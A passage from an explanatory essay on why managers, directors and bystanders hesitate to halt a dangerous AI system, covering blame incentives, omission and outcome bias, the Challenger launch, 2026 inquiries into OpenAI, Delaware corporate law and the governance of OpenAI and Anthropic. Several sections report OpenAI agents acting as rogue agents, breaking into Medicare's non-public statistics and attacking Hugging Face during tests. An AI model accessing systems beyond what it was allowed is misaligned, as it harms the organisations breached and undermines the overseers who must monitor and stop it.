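If C is 5 and H is 100, in any unit, the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. Someone who bore all the costs should therefore halt even when the alarm is probably false. (This agrees with the earlier rule for a two-week withdrawal. That rule counted the cost of halting whether or not the danger was real, while H here is the harm that remains after subtracting that cost.)

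The manager doesn't bear all the losses. Suppose the manager takes the full 5 for a needless halt, because everyone knows who ordered it. If nobody halts and the danger is real, twenty people share the blame for the 100 equally, so the manager's part is also 5. The manager's own threshold for halting is then 5/(5 + 5), or a 50% chance that the danger is real.

If the chance of danger is 30%, the expected loss to everyone together is 30 from carrying on and only 3.5 from halting. The manager's own expected loss is 1.5 from carrying on and 3.5 from halting, so a manager who thought only about blame would carry on.

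Even the 50% figure is optimistic, because it assumes people forgive a halt once they learn the danger was real. Often they never learn this, because if a company stops a model and nothing bad happens, critics can say nothing bad would have happened anyway. The manager then receives 5 units of blame for any halt, right or wrong, and at most 5 for carrying on, so no amount of evidence makes halting safer for the manager.

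| Who decides | Cost to them of a needless halt | Cost to them of a missed halt | They halt when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears every cost | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| One of 5 people who would share the blame | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| One of 20 people who would share the blame | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| One of 20, blamed even for a justified halt | 5 for any halt | 5 | Never |

These numbers are invented, and most managers care about more than their own reputations. But personal blame is also limited, since dismissal is the same penalty however large the harm. If the possible harm rose from 100 to 10,000, the right threshold would fall to 0.05%, while the manager's might hardly change.

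### Do people judge acting more harshly than doing nothing?

Blame may also be uneven because people see a halt as something a person did and letting the system run as something that happened. Omission bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player about to face a champion in a final. John knows that the champion is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another the champion orders it himself and John keeps quiet. John hopes the champion will get a stomach ache in both endings, but 37 of the students (65%) rated his silence as less immoral than the recommendation. The effect shrank when the researchers told 36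 students that John had been about to recommend the dressing before the champion ordered it. Of the 33 who saw his intentions as equal in both endings, only 10 thought the recommendation was worse.

Another of their experiments is closer to a decision about halting, because both options carry a risk. Forty-eight students considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In 13% of the comparisons students favoured doing nothing, although it was more dangerous. When the researchers swapped the two risks, making treatment more dangerous, students favoured it in only 2%. One student accepted that treatment was slightly safer in the original case but added that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

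The effect looked stronger with vaccines. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 students about a disease that killed 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it completely. They asked for the highest number of deaths per 10,000 from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. A vaccine that killed fewer than 10 would save lives overall, but 23% of the students would tolerate no deaths, and only 9% would accept 9 or 10. When the side effects would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted 9 deaths.

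Ritov and Baron also found that missing information made people less willing to act. They told 28 other students that only some children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects and that no test could identify those children. The overall risk was the same as before, but 12 students became less willing to vaccinate their child and 2 more willing. Telling students that only some children were at risk from the disease, and that these children couldn't be identified either, made no reliable difference. Someone deciding whether to halt an AI system nearly always lacks information, and may likewise treat that as a reason against halting it but not against letting it run.

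Other researchers have disputed these findings. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) challenged the vaccine studies. Critics thought that balancing one death rate against another confused people, and that the bias might disappear if each person saw only one version of a story instead of comparing two. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) tested the last objection by repeating the tennis experiment, along with a similar story about a witness, with 313 Americans who each read a single ending. Those who read about the harmful act still judged it more harshly than others judged the omission, by nearly half a standard deviation. With a gap of that size, someone judging the act would give a harsher rating than someone judging the omission about 62% of the time.

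But in one of their results, participants expected the characters to regret inaction more than action, although earlier researchers had assumed that regret and blame went together.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for blame than for people's own decisions. Some of its tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, so the true average may be lower.

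Omission bias is probably real but moderate. Most participants in the early studies didn't show it, and Ritov and Baron note that people in positions of responsibility sometimes show the opposite bias. It is also unclear whether keeping an AI system running counts as doing nothing. Releasing a model is an act, so omission bias might favour caution before a release. Once customers are using the model, withdrawing it becomes the act, and the bias would favour leaving it on.

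### Judging a decision by its result

People also judge decisions by how they turn out, even when luck determined the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that should relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases.

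Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online and found a larger effect, roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Outcome bias can lead people to blame a manager very little or very heavily for a missed halt. A manager who ignores a 20% chance of disaster will be lucky four times out of five, and each time the decision will look sound. After a disaster, people will probably judge the same decision more harshly than it deserves. After a successful halt, people see only the lost sales and the delay.

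Blame for a halt probably also depends on what people can learn about the alternative. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) asked people to judge a decision about changing a production process. People thought better of making the change than of leaving things alone, but this reversed when they learned that the rejected option would have gone even better. After a halt, a company's accountants can estimate the lost sales, but nobody can observe any accident the halt prevented.

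### When the cautious choice is the safe one

Drug regulators seem to face the opposite pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, doctors can often trace a patient's injury to it, but if the agency delays a good one, nobody can tell which of the patients who died of their disease would have been saved.

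Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise its approvals were too frequent to count. If a wrong approval and a wrong delay each do 50 units of harm, the FDA should withhold a drug when it is more likely than not to be harmful. But an official who takes 50 units of blame for a bad approval and 1 for a needless delay would withhold any drug with more than a 2% chance of being harmful.

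The evidence is mixed on whether regulators are too cautious, as critics conclude. In a 2019 study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting effective ones. They found that the usual statistical standard was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. People harmed by delay can also make themselves visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency soon announced quicker procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

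An AI developer would face similar pressure to be cautious if harm from its models were sudden and easy to trace. The attack on Hugging Face came close to that, but most of the harms in Perez's database did not. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased score may never learn that the score was the reason, let alone which company's model produced it.

Even a computer intrusion can go unnoticed. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if the company had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A developer therefore has some reason to fear blame for a dramatic accident with an identifiable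 victim, but much less reason to fear blame for slow or hidden harm.

### The Challenger launch

NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when the people who want a halt have to prove their case. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence on a conference call. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

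Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that he and his colleagues had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Normally a contractor had to show that it was safe. In terms of the formula, NASA required a probability of danger close to 100% before accepting a delay, even though waiting would have done little harm and launching put seven lives at risk.

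The familiar explanation is that managers knowingly gambled to keep to a schedule. The commission reached a similar conclusion, that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study based on NASA's records and interviews. She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules and did not believe they were gambling with lives. Since 1981 engineers and managers had repeatedly found damaged O-rings after flights, analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm that judgement. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", the phrase Blajev and Curtis later applied to pilots who land from unstable approaches.

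The engineers' case also looked weak by the usual standards. NASA expected numbers, and the engineers could not calculate how cold was too cold. Their charts showed damage after launches at both 53°F and 75°F, but they had not compared these flights with the undamaged ones. The commission later made that comparison and found damage on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

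Vaughan's account explains better than the familiar one why NASA had kept flying with a known fault for years. It is less convincing about the last evening, when Thiokol's managers set aside a clear recommendation from their own experts. In both accounts, only the engineers had to overcome the missing information, not the people who wanted to launch. If NASA had waited for a warmer day and flown safely, the engineers would have found it very hard to show that they had prevented anything.

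An AI safety team would be in much the same position if it had to prove a model was dangerous before anyone would delay it. Anthropic has promised to delay a model until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, but the promise applies only while the company has a significant lead.

### Did the inquiries of 2026 make a missed halt more costly?

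Baron and Hershey observed that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. In the autumn of 2026, several inquiries examined what went wrong at OpenAI and its rivals.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, came closest to accusing a company of failing to halt a system when it should have. On September 9 he wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked 16 questions, including why the company had continued, and wanted answers by October 1.

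Hawley's accusation went beyond the evidence he cited. That evidence came from a report by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, whose researchers spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the report did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Staff missed a halt if they knew during the attack, but if they found out afterwards, the failure was in their monitoring.

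OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that the company would cooperate fully. House members had asked OpenAI for incident logs by August 24, and it supplied only some of them, a week late. The magazine called the Senate investigation a "mild concession" to public opposition, not a path to serious regulation.

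The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has stronger tools. It confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and demands records of safety incidents and safeguards (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The agency also reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. But when the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI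 Over Consumer Risks*).

In Australia, OpenAI was criticized mainly for its silence. It learned of the Medicare breach in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on October 6 and opened with an apology. Altman declined to appear. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

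These inquiries have made an accident more costly for OpenAI as a company. It said publicly that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents, and it has notified over 100 organisations of them. That spending is still small compared with the roughly $184 million a day that Anthropic would forgo by withdrawing all its products.

The threshold also depends on how investors, customers or an employee's own boss will react to a needless halt, which these officials don't control. In the worked example, an inquiry that raised a manager's share of the blame for a missed halt from 5 to 20 would lower the manager's threshold from 50% to 20%, still well above the right threshold of about 5%. An engineer running a test may feel even less of a change, because the senators and regulators have questioned companies and their top executives.

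Inquiries that begin after a company reports an accident may also discourage the next report. The Australian hearing partly avoided this problem by criticising OpenAI for telling the government late, which also raised the risk of staying silent. OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

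Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. These alarms could affect individual decisions more than the hearings do. If OpenAI records each alarm and who received it, an employee who lets a test continue will find it harder to claim ignorance later, and an investigator will know whom to ask.

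## Do directors risk being sued for halting a profitable product?

A log showing who received an alarm could also become evidence in a lawsuit against a company's directors. Shareholders can sue directors over decisions that damage the company, and withdrawing a product that earns millions of dollars a day may look like one. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines their directors' duties. Under that law, shareholders would have very little chance of winning damages over a halt that the directors had properly considered. Directors who never asked about the danger would face a greater legal risk.

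### What Delaware law expects

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to consider the information reasonably available before they decide, and they breach it only through gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without a valuation study. Delaware's Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, even though the sale price was well above the stock's market price.

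The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own. A director who held a large stake in a rival and voted to withdraw the company's best model might breach it. A director who knowingly ignored a duty would also breach it, even with nothing to gain.

When shareholders challenge a decision, courts presume under the business judgment rule that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders rebut this presumption, courts uphold any decision that has a rational business purpose, without judging whether it was wise. Avoiding lawsuits, new regulation or a loss of customers' trust would each count as a rational purpose for halting a product.

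Delaware's legislature added further protection in 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers. Section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Most large companies' charters include this protection, which lawyers call exculpation. It doesn't cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. If a board withdrew a model after a ten-minute phone call and the alarm proved false, a court might find the directors grossly negligent, but they would owe no damages if their charter had this protection.

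Directors who are sued very rarely pay from their own pockets. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) searched 25 years of American cases and found only 13 in which outside directors of public companies had done so. Insurers or the companies paid in the rest.

### Must directors put profit first?

People who think the law forbids a costly halt usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company held more than $50 million in cash and bonds. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut car prices, and said he wished to spread the benefits of industry to more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares and were building their own cars, sued him.

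The Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and it ordered Ford Motor Company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Henry Ford build his planned plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts. The court thus left decisions about production to management, and its ruling does not bind courts in other states.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware case, better supports the profit-first view. eBay owned 28% of Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders adopted measures to limit eBay's stake and to stop any future owner from making the site more commercial. The court struck down two of the measures and upheld a third. It held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly rejects increasing the company's value for its shareholders. It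 did not order Craigslist to charge for more ads.

In both cases, controlling owners had used their power against a minority shareholder and said openly that profit was not their aim. The directors of an ordinary company could face the same problem if they announced they were withdrawing a model for humanity's sake and at shareholders' expense. They would be much safer if they recorded how an accident would also hurt the company, as it usually would.

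Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives another example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He argues that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's offer just because they distrusted him, since he was offering far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The example has limited relevance to a halt, because Delaware requires directors to seek the best price mainly once they have decided to sell control of a company, and a board that withdraws a product isn't selling control.

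### Liability for ignoring a danger

Directors can also be sued for doing too little. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention.

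Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this idea in 2006. Directors are liable if they never tried to set up such a system, or if they had one and consciously ignored the information it produced. Either failure counts as bad faith, so exculpation doesn't apply. Plaintiffs rarely won these cases until two decisions made the threat more serious.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a listeria outbreak in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

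In the Boeing case (2021), shareholders sued after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. They alleged that the board had no regular way of monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash, and that afterwards it treated the crash as a public relations problem while the plane kept flying. The judge found their account plausible enough for the case to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting fault. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, which also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience. Neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

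A board that ignored a serious warning about an AI system could face the same kind of claim, since preventing dangerous behaviour is as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. But shareholders would have to show that the directors knew of the warning or had made no real effort to learn of such warnings. Because they would be suing on the company's behalf, they would also have to show that the company had lost money. Outsiders harmed by the system could not bring this kind of claim.

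Plaintiffs who accuse directors of poor oversight would have a stronger case if the company had also broken a law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to get into US government agencies. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, though the committees reported poorly, and the plaintiffs identified no law that the company had violated. California's SB 53 may help plaintiffs in AI cases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the safety framework it published to comply with the law.

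The review also describes a possible test case. On June 27, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber test but advised that the test did not have to stop. Nobody outside the company knows whether that warning reached the Safety and Security Committee. Blue Bell had no comparable committee, but OpenAI does, so shareholders would probably need to prove that directors heard the warning and consciously ignored it.

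A board could also read a warning, discuss it and lawfully decide to keep selling the product. The business judgment rule protects that decision much as it protects a halt. Oversight law therefore gives directors a strong reason to ask for safety reports and a weaker one to act on them.

### What changes for a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires such a company to name a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

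Under Section 365, directors who strike this balance meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. They can openly accept a loss to shareholders to protect the public, so the reasoning in *eBay* is much less of a threat to them.

Under section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They need to hold 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, The Tech Portal valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, and 2% of that is $22 billion. Listing the company therefore cut the stake needed to sue from billions of dollars to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price.

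More shareholders can now sue over a halt, but they would still have to overcome the protection that section 365 gives directors. That section also protects directors who keep a model running, and it gives the people at risk from that model no right to sue. The law for public benefit corporations makes a halt easier to defend, but it doesn't make it much easier to hold directors liable for failing to order one.

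### OpenAI's mission-only duty

OpenAI's directors have stricter instructions. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California demanded commitments in return for not objecting. On safety and security issues, directors of the operating company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If a shareholder complained that a safety halt had cost too much, the directors could answer that they were required to disregard that cost.

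Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that state attorneys general could also, in principle, enforce the rule by intervening if, for commercial reasons, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee failed to halt a dangerous release. No official has that power over Anthropic's ordinary balancing decisions.

The nonprofit alone appoints the operating company's directors, and it can remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the common shares at the time of the restructuring. If every share counts equally and the nonprofit votes against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Investors who wanted to remove directors over a halt would find it very difficult to get that many votes.

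The arrangement has weaknesses that depend less on investors' votes:

- OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the mission-only duty covers.
- In September 2026, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the operating company's board. The agreement required a second independent director by late October.
- The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears this will encourage it to favour speed.

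A director who sits on both boards must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but consider them when setting the budget for the next one. Even a conscientious person may find that hard. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and its critics want it to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its powers afterward.

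### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, with a structure that gives outside investors a financial stake but little control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Public investors buy Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

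The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a director it can't appoint alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

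| Action | Who can take it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order a halt against the chief executive's wishes | Any four of the seven directors | Staff must carry it out |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Any four directors | The trust can't do it directly |
| Replace the three directors elected by the trust alone | The trust | None from ordinary shareholders |
| Replace the three elected by shareholders | The founders, with 50.1% of votes | A majority of founders must agree |
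| Replace the seventh director | The trust | The nominating committee must consent |

If the trust wanted a halt and the founders opposed it, the three directors chosen by each side could vote with that side, leaving the seventh to decide. Both the trust and the founders would have helped choose that person. If the trustees disliked the result, they could replace their own three directors but would still be one vote short of a majority.

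The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that they can do this with the support of employees, who hold a special Class E share for certain limited votes. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. But loops also noted that the trust agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore can't fully check how secure the trustees are.

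Public investors can't vote out the directors over a halt, even if all of them object, unless the founders can't agree among themselves. In that case, the founders' votes are cast in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Outside shareholders would then decide the matter.

### A withdrawal on a 10% estimate

Suppose a listed developer's best-selling model earns $50 million a day. Its safety team estimates a 10% chance that the model will help someone cause a disaster costing $100 billion, of which the company would bear $25 billion in damages, fines and lost business. The directors question the team and an outside evaluator for two days, then withdraw the model for 30 days, which costs $1.5 billion in sales.

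The expected harm is 10% of $100 billion, or $10 billion. The company would bear $2.5 billion of that, which is more than the sales it gives up, so even directors who cared only about shareholders could justify the withdrawal. If the company's share of the damage were only $10 billion of the $100 billion, its expected loss would be $1 billion, less than the lost sales. Even then, a court would ask whether the directors had informed themselves and had a rational reason, rather than redo the calculation.

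Now suppose the danger turns out not to be real, and everyone who lost money calls a lawyer.

Shareholders would be suing on the company's behalf, so they would first have to ask the board to bring the case or show that most directors could not judge such a request fairly. These directors have no conflict of interest and have a record of two days of questioning, so a judge would probably dismiss the case early. At a public benefit corporation, shareholders could also claim that the board had struck the wrong balance, but they would probably lose that claim too.

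Customers would sue the company rather than its directors, who are not parties to its contracts. Software contracts usually let the supplier suspend a service for safety or security reasons and limit its liability. Subscribers might get refunds, and large customers might get credits for the downtime. A customer with a negotiated guarantee of continuous service could win more, so the company should check those contracts before it needs to halt the product.

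**Cloud suppliers** would have no claim as long as the company kept paying for the computing power it had reserved. A long halt could become a legal problem if the company ran short of cash and missed payments. If it became insolvent, its creditors could sue the directors on its behalf, but the business judgment rule would still apply.

The most serious threat comes from securities plaintiffs, investors who claim that the company misled them. A withdrawal that lowers the share price gives them a reason to look for misleading statements. They might argue that managers had known of the danger for months while telling investors that the model was safe, and they would not need to show that the halt was wrong.

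Investors who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a false prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, so they would have to drop by more than a quarter to fall below the $83 offer price. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the prospectus also warns that the company's public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so investors would struggle to claim that a halt was unthinkable. But a general warning is a poor defence if the company already knew about a specific danger.

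Managers could be reluctant to halt a product for fear of a securities suit, because withdrawing it reveals what they knew. Waiting increases the legal risk, since more people buy shares in the meantime. Directors who halt the product and disclose the problem soon after a warning have the least delay to explain.

### The law, belief or fear of replacement?

The law gives directors little reason to leave a dangerous model running, but they may think it gives them a strong one. In *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007), Jacob Rose gave experienced corporate directors hypothetical decisions. They recognised the ethical problems but sometimes chose a lawful option that did more harm, because they believed the law required them to maximise shareholder value. The study is old and its decisions had no real consequences, but it shows that a mistaken view of the law can influence a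 board.

Opinions about AI companies are similarly confused. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an online essay, argues that Anthropic could legally close itself but leaves open whether OpenAI could. It also argues that fear of investors' lawsuits would be a terrible excuse for risking human extinction. One reader replies that shareholders would have to agree to a closure. Formally dissolving a Delaware corporation does require a majority of the voting shares, but a board can withdraw a product or stop a training run without asking shareholders. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would probably be enough even to dissolve the company.

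Directors who halt a profitable product are more likely to be replaced than to lose in court. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote directors out without proving that they did anything wrong, and a wealthy investor can campaign to remove them. OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders in 2023, but three of the four who dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats within days because the staff revolted.

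Companies can reduce this fear by changing who holds the votes. Anthropic's first draft prospectus had no founders' share, but a later draft added one before the company sold stock to the public. The Legal 500 contrasts this with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders tried to strengthen their control seven years after listing and are now defending the change in a Delaware court. With the founders' share, Anthropic's founders can order an expensive halt, or refuse to order one, without worrying that investors will remove them.

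## Why may nobody act when several parties could stop a system?

A developer's directors share the power to stop its models with several outsiders, such as the cloud host that runs the chips and the businesses that build products on the models. Having more parties who can order a halt may not make one more likely, because each can leave the decision to another. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to act less when others could act too.

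### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. New York University students sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. Every other voice each student heard was a recording. A man who had said he was prone to seizures later began to stammer and choke, and begged for help. The students couldn't tell how anyone else was reacting.

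Of the students who thought only they could hear him, 85% went for help before his microphone cut out, about two minutes after he began. The share fell to 62% among students who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were. Students who believed others were listening shared the responsibility for helping and any blame for not helping, and each could assume that someone else had already gone.

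The students who stayed in their rooms were worried. Many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in, and they asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Nobody who had waited three minutes went for help after that. The students also said that the other listeners had made no difference to them, so people may not notice when the presence of others keeps them from acting.

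The man needed only one helper, however, and a larger group contains more possible helpers. If each of n listeners goes for help with probability P, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − P)^n

The percentages above imply that the chance of at least one person going for help by the end of the seizure was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. By then, the extra listeners almost exactly made up for each one's reluctance. But after 45 seconds, a lone listener would have gone for help about half the time, while nobody in a group of five would have gone. These groups are hypothetical, and only 13 students heard the seizure alone and 13 with four supposed others, so the figures are rough. They suggest that the main effect of adding bystanders was delay, which matters a good deal if an AI agent can do serious damage in a minute.

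Outside the laboratory, people help more often than the experiment's reputation suggests. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

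PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that the researchers counted even a calming touch as an intervention, and that the footage came from districts with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders may have been drinking. The result is still compatible with the seizure experiment, since someone in a crowd can step in even if each person there is less willing to help than they would be alone. People in the street could also see the fight and one another. Companies that share control of an AI system are often closer to the students' position, because each knows little about what the others have noticed or done.

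### One escalator, two accidents

More than a dozen riders passed a man trapped on an escalator near Boston in February 2026, and none pressed its stop button or immediately called the emergency services, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). The inspector on duty was working through a list of tasks for opening the station.

Diffusion of responsibility may explain some of this, but the passers-by may not have thought of the button. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

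After the February accident, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the rider ahead of her hit the emergency stop, and she escaped with a hand injury. The escalator stopped within about two minutes, according to Perez. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June case in which passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone's clothing, and that person was unhurt.

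The campaign may have helped, but two accidents on one escalator can't prove it. Riders would have learned the same lesson from news coverage of the February death, and the person who pressed the button in July was standing beside the emergency. Still, a campaign like this addresses a common cause of hesitation. When Darley and Latané asked 65 students what they had thought during the seizure, 18 chose "I didn't know what to do".

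### The volunteer's dilemma

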